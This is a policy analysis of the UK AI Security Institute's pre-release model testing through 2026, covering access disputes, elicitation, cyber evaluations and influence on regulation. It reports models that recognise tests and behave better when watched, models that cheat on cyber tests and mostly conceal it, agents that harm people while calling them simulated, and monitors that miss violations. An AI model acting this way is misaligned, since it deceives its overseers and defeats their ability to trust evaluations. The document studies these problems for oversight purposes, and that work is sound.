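At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test new models before release. The UK institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun such tests. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given it early access to their newest models. Both reports can be true, because the institute needed only one willing company to begin.

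Access had improved by the end of 2024. AISI lists joint British and American tests of two models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge made at a summit in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute had been among the testers. In its reply, Google did not say when the institute had tested the model, and a test after the launch cannot protect the first customers. In December 2025, the institute and Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement.

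| When | Model | Did the UK institute have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Yes |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disputed |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Early September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No |
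| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes |

These are the best-documented cases, but they are not a representative sample. The institute has tested many more models, and a refusal is more likely to make the news than a routine test.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to the UK institute. Anthropic offered it only to vetted American organisations working on cyber-defence and the life sciences. The model therefore posed less danger to the British public than a chatbot on general sale, but British officials also knew less about what it could do. In the same week, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as having a "critical"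 level of cyber ability.

The reason for Anthropic's decision became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked that American agencies test both companies' new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American computer systems before partners saw the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American agencies had already finished testing it. Kelly names three models that the request reportedly covered, all launched on 22 September, two days before the request became public.

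*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays the Telegraph's 11 October report that the administration had reversed its decision. The commonly cited 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, at least five weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1. The institute has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which shows that access did resume in practice.

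It is hard to estimate how much protection the public lost. The companies still had their own testers, and American agencies were examining the models, so they may have found the flaws that the UK institute would have found. The public lost protection from any flaws that only the UK institute would have noticed, and the British government lost early knowledge of what the models could do. The second loss is more certain, because the White House wanted American officials to know first.

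The institute also paused its highest-risk cyber tests that summer, after the incident in which AI agents acted against real people. It resumed most testing at the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### How long a test takes

The UK institute planned in 2024 for tests lasting a few weeks, but it rarely publishes how long it had with a particular model. The longest known case is its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which lasted months. That was a standing collaboration, so it is weak evidence of how long testers usually have with a finished model before its launch.

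Outsiders can at least measure how long they wait for results. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after the model's launch, and the one on o1 after 13 days. The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour 25 days after OpenAI released the model. These delays matter to a hospital or bank that has to decide in the first week whether to allow a new model into its systems. They do not slow repairs, because developers get the results much sooner.

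A model tested early may differ from the one released, because developers keep changing it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a disagreement in spring 2026 over whether Mythos Preview was better at cyber-attacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people had tested an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which the UK institute tested, was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Testers who get an early version have more time to report flaws but may underestimate what the released product can do. Testing both versions would be the obvious remedy, if the developer is willing to provide them.

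Even a test done promptly before release may come too late for some dangers, because a company's staff can use a powerful model for months before the public sees it, including to build the next one. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute has begun to test for these risks. In April 2026, it reported that it had used early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to simulate models at work inside an AI company, and had looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. But the developer could have been using each model internally well before sharing those early versions.

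### What a legal right of access would change

The EU AI Office has the powers that critics want for the UK institute. Under the EU's AI Act, duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. A developer that refuses the office access to a model now risks a fine, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, while one that refuses the UK institute risks only bad publicity.

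Those powers were four months old in December 2026. The office does not have to announce a request for documents, so it could have used them without any public case. It is too early to tell whether companies share more with a body that can fine them, or whether they respond through their lawyers and share less, as defenders of the voluntary system expect.

The Act would probably have done little about the events of September 2026. It does not require developers to get a model approved before release. The office evaluates models to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, and it has authority only if the developer places the model on the European market. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so the office probably had no authority over it. A company facing conflicting requests from the White House and Europe could also delay its European launch, which would satisfy both governments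 but leave European testers without the model.

A British law could go further than the EU's and require access before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a statutory power of access among the ten gaps it identifies. Such a law's force would depend on how much a company wants to sell its model in Britain. It would be weakest over models that the company or its government prefers to keep at home, and those may well be the most dangerous.

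### Bringing out what a model can do

A model's score depends partly on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it software tools, better instructions or more time. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a pass rate alone does not show how many more tasks the model might solve with further engineering, and that ordinary bugs in the test can make a model look weaker than it is.

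The clearest measurements are of how test results change with computing effort. An AI agent works by reading and producing tokens, which are fragments of text, and testers usually stop it after a fixed number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (summer 2026) reports how results changed as staff raised that limit step by step. About 8% of the institute's set of short cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. One simulated network attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

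A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a skilled person longer also take an agent more tokens. The longest tasks are often the ones that worry governments most. The institute summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. An official who read only the first figure would not know that the models could usually complete hacking tasks that take a person more than a full working day.

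The low token limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. With the low limit, the institute had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the high limit. If that ratio applied to the earlier estimate, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. A ministry that planned its defences around the slower trend would have much less time than it expected.

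More computing does not always help. On a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The institute thinks more computing helps where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It has so far confirmed the link between human time and tokens only for cyber and software tasks. Progress was also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

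Thorough elicitation makes the timing problem worse. The study of tokens and human time covered 78 of the institute's cyber tasks. Running each one ten times would take up to 2 billion tokens at the low limit and 39 billion at the high one, and testers might have only the few days before a launch to do it. The institute now tests models at several limits and is trying to predict results at high limits from runs at lower ones. It has also released a tool that stops a test early once the estimate is stable and uses the saved computing power where the result is still uncertain. It is not yet known whether these shortcuts work for the hardest tasks.

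Other choices by the testers also affect the results. When the AI Security Institute ran a joint exercise with Singapore and other countries, it noted that earlier rounds had shown that small changes in method could have a large effect on the outcome. Two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and report different abilities solely because their procedures differed.

### Models that suspect a test

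Elicitation concerns what a model can do, but some tests examine what it will do when nobody has told it to misbehave, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a task. The results predict behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the results misleading.

In one 2026 test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's December findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an earlier estimate by Anthropic that Mythos Preview had privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests,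 so the actual rise may be smaller or larger than the difference between them.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could weaken a clean result. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous habit, which would appear in 10% of runs if the model believed the situation was real. A model without the habit never misbehaves. Testers run the model 100 times and see nothing wrong.

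A model that has the habit and never suspects a test would get through 100 runs cleanly with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, so 100 clean runs would let officials practically rule the habit out. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. The habit can then appear only in the other 4%, so it shows up in 0.4% of runs overall. The chance of 100 clean runs is now 0.996^100, or 67%, and seeing them lowers the officials' estimate of the probability that the model has the habit only from 20% to about 14%. They would need about 2,600 clean runs to be as sure as in the first case.

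This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that suspicion always improves behaviour. The 96% figure shows only that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, which may not have changed its behaviour. A model that was equally suspicious in ordinary use would be a smaller problem for testers, because it would have no way to behave well only in tests. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and what it does differently as a result.

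There is some evidence on whether tests are sound. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the same article, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of that influence. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might become more reckless because it thinks nothing is at stake.

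An experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 suggests that the model behaves more carefully when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely, the newest models' good behaviour in tests deserves the least trust.

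Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In April 2026 the institute placed an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, the identity of one of its staff and part of its research history. Testers can make the setting more realistic, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems will also be good at noticing that a system is a replica.

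The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether models are getting safer. After the incident that led the institute to pause some of its tests, the institute and Anthropic both studied how different models behaved in similar situations. Newer models behaved better than the one involved. XenoSpectrum (2026), a technology news site, reports that the two organisations disagree on whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If the models were only responding to the test, customers are no safer despite the better results.

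### Which results to believe

Failures are more informative than successes, though they too are open to doubt if the model suspected it was being tested. A developer may argue that its model misbehaved only because it thought the test was a game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this defence by re-creating the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was acting against were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that it is in a simulation. A model that adopts that belief on poor grounds during a test could also do so in real use.

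A hole in a safeguard is easier to confirm. If a tester gets past a filter, the developer can repeat the attack and watch it succeed, whether or not the model had identified the session as a test. The hole is real even though the finding applies only to the version tested and a tester with inside information may have had an easier time than a criminal would.

High scores for dangerous abilities also need to be checked for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute looked for cheating in its cyber tests and found it in all five models it examined. Most of the models did not disclose it when asked. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut has not shown that it can break into the kind of system the test was imitating, so its score may be too high. A tight limit on computing, on the other hand, makes the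 score too low. Testers can tell a genuine attack from a shortcut by reading the record of what the agent did. A success that passes this check proves that the ability exists, and better elicitation later can only add to it.

A low score shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools and computing the testers gave it. That is still useful if the score had stopped rising with extra effort, as it did on the health questions, or if real attackers could not afford much more than the testers spent. It is weak evidence if the score was still rising when testing stopped. A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence still, because the model may have recognised the test, and more computing doesn't fix that. Hearing "we found no way to make it do this" may justify ordinary caution from a minister, but it cannot justify dropping other defences.

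The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concludes that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, watching them in use and responding to incidents. Watching models is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's own tests of unreleased models to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. They found that many of these were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

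## Whether governments learn from the institutes and act

An institute's tests can be useful even if no developer changes anything, as long as they help officials make better decisions. In 2026 the British government publicly cited the UK institute's findings at least three times when it acted: in a letter to businesses in April, a statement by the prime minister in November and security advice in December. In each case, one can ask where else officials could have learned the same thing and whether they would have acted the same way without the findings.

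### Two years of results

The UK institute had already given officials a baseline in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level. They could consistently write accurate protocols for complex experiments and help users troubleshoot them, partly by interpreting images. With search tools or the ability to run code, they could assist with parts of biological design and sometimes automate them. They were also improving at cyber tasks at every level of difficulty. The institute also found that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets.

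Much of this was already known. Developers publish test scores with their new models, and the report's estimate that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months came from outside data. The report added a long series of results from a single tester, covering rival companies, which the UK AI Security Institute called its first public analysis of the trends. Developers choose their own tests and conditions, so their scores are a poor guide to how different companies' models compare. The UK government promised that the report would inform policy decisions but did not say which ones.

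Repeated measurement proved useful four months later, when it allowed ministers to tell businesses that progress had sped up.

### The Mythos test and the letter to businesses

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release, officials had to decide whether to believe the company's claims about the danger. Such claims also advertise the model as powerful. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics later accused Anthropic of exaggerating, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 had launched without causing a catastrophe.

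The UK's AI Security Institute was able to test the model itself, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the other, the model attacks a simulated network. Attacking one of these, a company network called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete another simulation centred on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so testers learned little about what it could do to the machinery.

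The simulated networks had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Testers had also given the model access to the networks and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited the institute's test as evidence that the threat had changed, and said that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The institute had estimated the doubling time for cyber abilities at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes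 the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the ministers rounded down the February figure, they raised the implied growth over a year from about sixfold to eightfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the February estimate, though the institute didn't know whether that was a new trend or a single jump.

In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme for basic protections, and sign up for alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre. They wrote that the government recommended the same measures against traditional attacks. The test therefore did not change what businesses should do. It could help only by getting more of them to do it, or to do it sooner.

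A little evidence suggests that the letter got leaders' attention. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a commentator who called the letter "an alarm bell" and singled out the doubling time as the detail that should stop every leader in their tracks. A rise above the usual rate in Cyber Essentials certificates or sign-ups for the alerts after 15 April would be much better evidence, and the government could check for one.

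Ministers would probably have issued some warning even without the institute. Anthropic devoted a chapter of its report on Mythos to cyber, and the letter also mentions that OpenAI had expanded its programme for cyber-defenders the night before. The cyber security bill the letter cites was already before parliament. But without testers of their own, ministers would have been passing on a company's description of its own product. The institute's testing allowed them to tell businesses that the government had an "independently verified" assessment.

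Other parts of the response moved more slowly. The letter promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave the plan's publication date as 9 December, almost eight months after the letter.

### The hardened network and the advice that followed

The Mythos evaluation had warned that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. The institute therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The institute did not plant a weak route in Zero Energy for models to find, as it had in earlier networks.

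OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts between 10 and 13 November, a few days before its release. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, typically taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed on all 12 attempts about 5% of the time, so the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable, but not that it never fails. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

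The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and that the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The next version of the test will have separate tests for breaking in and for moving around inside the network.

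The NCSC published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December, the same day as the results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to remove from the internet whatever doesn't need to be there and install security updates on the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also advised them to assume that an old system they can neither update nor monitor may already be compromised. It said a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, but warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation.

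The general warning would have come anyway. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months. It also reports that a senior NCSC official expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because AI favours attackers. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November before the Zero Energy results, predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

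The December advice is nonetheless the clearest public case of another official body using one of the institute's findings. In April the government had told companies to fix outdated software. In December the NCSC told them how quickly to do it, and used the institute's estimate of how far open models lag to forecast that similar abilities would probably reach openly available models during 2027. By the NCSC's own account the measures were not new, and it might have set the same deadline after reading OpenAI's safety documents. It is also too early to know whether anyone is installing updates faster.

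The warning was late in one respect. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of September, also defeated Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network. Customers had been using the model, with its safeguards on, for almost three months before the public learned that it could do this. Part of the problem is that building a network good enough to test the best models takes longer than the models need to surpass it.

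The attack figures also don't settle whether the warnings helped. Martin reports that by late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that the warnings had worked or that they had been a false alarm. A false alarm became less likely in November. According to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined. However, the prime minister gave no underlying numbers, and some of the rise may have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

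### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to Andy Burnham about a different danger, that companies are now using AI to build their next models. Researchers would call this process recursive self-improvement if it no longer needed people. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

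ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, suggests that most of the evidence on how far companies had automated their research came from organisations other than the institutes. According to OpenAI's figures, each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated from internal company data that this automation was making models improve about twice as fast.

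In the institute's own tests of oversight, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When they used it to monitor another model, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when they also showed it the other model's written reasoning. This is worrying because people who monitor models usually hope that reading the models' reasoning will make misconduct easier to spot.

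In response, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also set out four principles for an international agreement that he wants to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency next year: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI used for good. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Before the G20 meets in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new standards for discussion.

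Little of this can have begun with the letter, because nobody could have planned a cabinet committee and an international agreement overnight. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures on 12 October. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, said that the principles echoed many in a report his committee had published a fortnight earlier. The day before the letter, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he told MPs that even some people in the AI companies thought governments had to intervene. A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government suspected AI tools had enabled, gave him another reason to act.

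The institute probably influenced Burnham earlier. The Prime Minister's Office refers to conversations with the institute over recent days, and Burnham named it as one source of his intervention, along with the AI companies and other leaders. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The letter also let Burnham cite his own officials in public instead of asking people to trust what the developers had told him in private.

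No comparable American case is public. Neither of the reported triggers for the June export controls was a finding by the US centre. In September the White House asked to test new models before the British did, which suggests that it valued knowing first, but not that it decided anything differently as a result. Because the administration has restricted what the centre publishes, there may be a good example that nobody outside government has seen.

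### Agreement with other evaluators

Several organisations measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and so roughly how long governments have to prepare.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's Trends Report, December 2025 | Overall performance, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| UK institute, most of 2025 | Its own cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
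| UK institute, 2026 | Its own cyber tests of two recent open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The AI Security Institute based its newer estimate on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI, a private research group, published its figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two estimates overlap, and the remaining difference hardly affects the NCSC's advice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around 17 November, so an equally capable open model would arrive in March 2027 if the lag is four months and in June if it is seven, and both dates fit "during 2027".

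Private testers also found the jump in ability that preceded Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, so Irregular's tests also found a limit. The institute's Zero Energy test showed that an ability had arrived but not how far it extends, because one model always failed and the other always succeeded.

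OpenAI had already drawn much the same conclusion. In August it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model can reach that level by, for example, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) confirmed the rating when it released GPT-6 Astra, and the institute's December results supported it three months later.

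Agreement of this kind makes each result more believable only to the extent that the testers could have made different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that two evaluators each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If they share a flaw, such as giving models too little computing time, they may both be wrong 20% of the time, and the second estimate adds no evidence. Irregular and the UK institute used different tasks, which is reassuring, but neither can be sure it got a model to show everything it can do.

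The agreement also suggests that the institute's measurement was redundant. Anyone with enough money can download an open model, buy access to a closed one and compare them. If the institute had never measured that gap, the NCSC could have used Epoch AI's figure and given the same advice. The institute's effort wasn't necessarily wasted, because nobody knew beforehand that the results would agree. If Zero Energy had defeated GPT-6.2 Astra, officials would have had a reason to doubt OpenAI's rating. When the institute's results match those of outsiders, officials also have some reason to trust its measurements that nobody else can repeat. For public models, though, a government could buy much of this checking from private firms.

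### What the institute can see and what it cannot

The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra several days before the public did, with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. Such access is rare but not exclusive to governments. METR, for example, used companies' internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research.

Knowledge of real attacks is harder for a private tester to get. Victims report attacks to the NCSC, which also has access to intelligence, and the UK government says the NCSC and the defence science agencies work closely with the institute. When the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, people who know how attackers behave helped decide what a realistic target looks like. But the intelligence comes from the NCSC, so the institute contributes by combining it with AI expertise.

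What happens inside developers is largely hidden from governments and their institutes. According to the November letter to Burnham, as reported by ai-monitor, companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester gets them, and may never release some of them. The estimates of the lag between open and closed models start from a closed model's release, so they do not measure how far ahead the companies' unreleased models are. The directors were most worried about how much of AI research AI now does, but on this the letter relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to report about themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, sets out the evidence that would help governments and the public track this, and warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure it.

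Even the supervision of these internal systems is mostly automatic. According to ai-monitor's report on the letter, about 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read around 50 of those, or one in 2,000. An outside tester trying to learn how often the agents misbehave would have to trust the monitor or read far more transcripts than the company does. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham's third principle would allow independent experts to work inside the companies, but on 30 November he presented it only as the start of a conversation.

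## Influence on laws, standards and codes of practice

A clause in a law or technical standard can direct companies for years, whereas a minister may use a piece of advice only once. An institute that shaped such a clause might do more good than one that found many flaws in AI systems. This influence is hard to establish, though, because the people who write rules for AI read many of the same documents and often know each other.

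To help distinguish influence from resemblance, evaluators can ask whether the institute took part before the text was fixed, whether the idea or wording appeared first in its work, whether the drafters credit it, and whether another source could explain the text just as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute recommends 20 measures and a new law contains 12 of them. If developers' own policies already included 11 of those 12, only one measure is a candidate for influence, and evaluators would still have to show that the drafters took it from the institute.

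In the table, "documented" means that public records show the institute's role in shaping the text. "Plausible" means that the institute had an opportunity to influence the text and the content fits, but other sources would also explain it. "Unsupported" means that no known evidence links an institute to the text.

| Text | Did an institute take part? | Did the idea start there? | Do the drafters credit it? | Other likely sources | Grade |
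|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The UK government did; the institute's own role is unclear | No | No | Companies' policies, earlier pledges | Plausible |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The EU AI Office ran the process; no known role for the UK institute | Mostly not | None known | Companies' policies, the Seoul commitments | Plausible |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | None known | No | They credit a state expert group | Companies' policies, the Seoul commitments | Unsupported |
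| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | None known | No | The governor credits California's law | SB 53 | Unsupported |
| NIST's AI 800 series (from 2024) | The US centre leads the work | In part | Yes | Existing research on measurement | Documented |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | None known | No | None known | Years of committee work | Unsupported |
| International AI Safety Report (from 2024) | The UK institute coordinated it | No | Yes | The outside experts who wrote it | Documented |

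### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would set out how the company assesses severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came too close to posing them. In extreme cases, the company would not develop or release the model.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) credits the British and Korean governments with securing these promises. It says they built on the Bletchley agreements, earlier American commitments and the Hiroshima code of conduct. It mentions an AI safety institute only when reporting a Korean minister's hope that companies will build networks with one.

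The central idea was also older than the institute. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how ministers encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. The institute's staff may well have advised the British negotiators, since they worked in the same department, but the commitments would probably have been much the same without that advice.

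The institute's influence is most likely to appear in the passage on testing. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, companies should consider, as appropriate, the results of tests by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the US, so the wording does not guarantee the UK institute a role. The institute could take part as an independent evaluator or with US government approval, which was missing for a time in autumn 2026. A negotiator seeking mainly to secure the institute's access would probably have asked for stronger wording.

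The AI Security Institute's later work on the frameworks is better documented. In September 2024, it announced an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on their design. The following February, it published papers on using safety cases to implement the frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Other industries have used safety cases for decades, so a future AI law requiring them would not by itself show that the idea came from the institute.

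The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the summit in France in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published policies by that December, out of the 20 that had made the commitments. The list includes ten of the original 16 companies, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

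### The European code and the American state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and the EU AI Office organised it. The office belongs to the international network of institutes, so in one sense an institute certainly influenced the code. But the Act gave the office the job of running that process, so its role is not evidence of whether voluntary testing bodies shape law.

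The UK institute's strongest link to the code is through Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired both the International AI Safety Report, which the institute coordinated, and one of the groups that drafted the code. He could have carried ideas from the report to the code. But he was prominent in discussions of these risks before the report existed, and the code's central requirement, a written safety framework, was already in companies' policies and the Seoul commitments.

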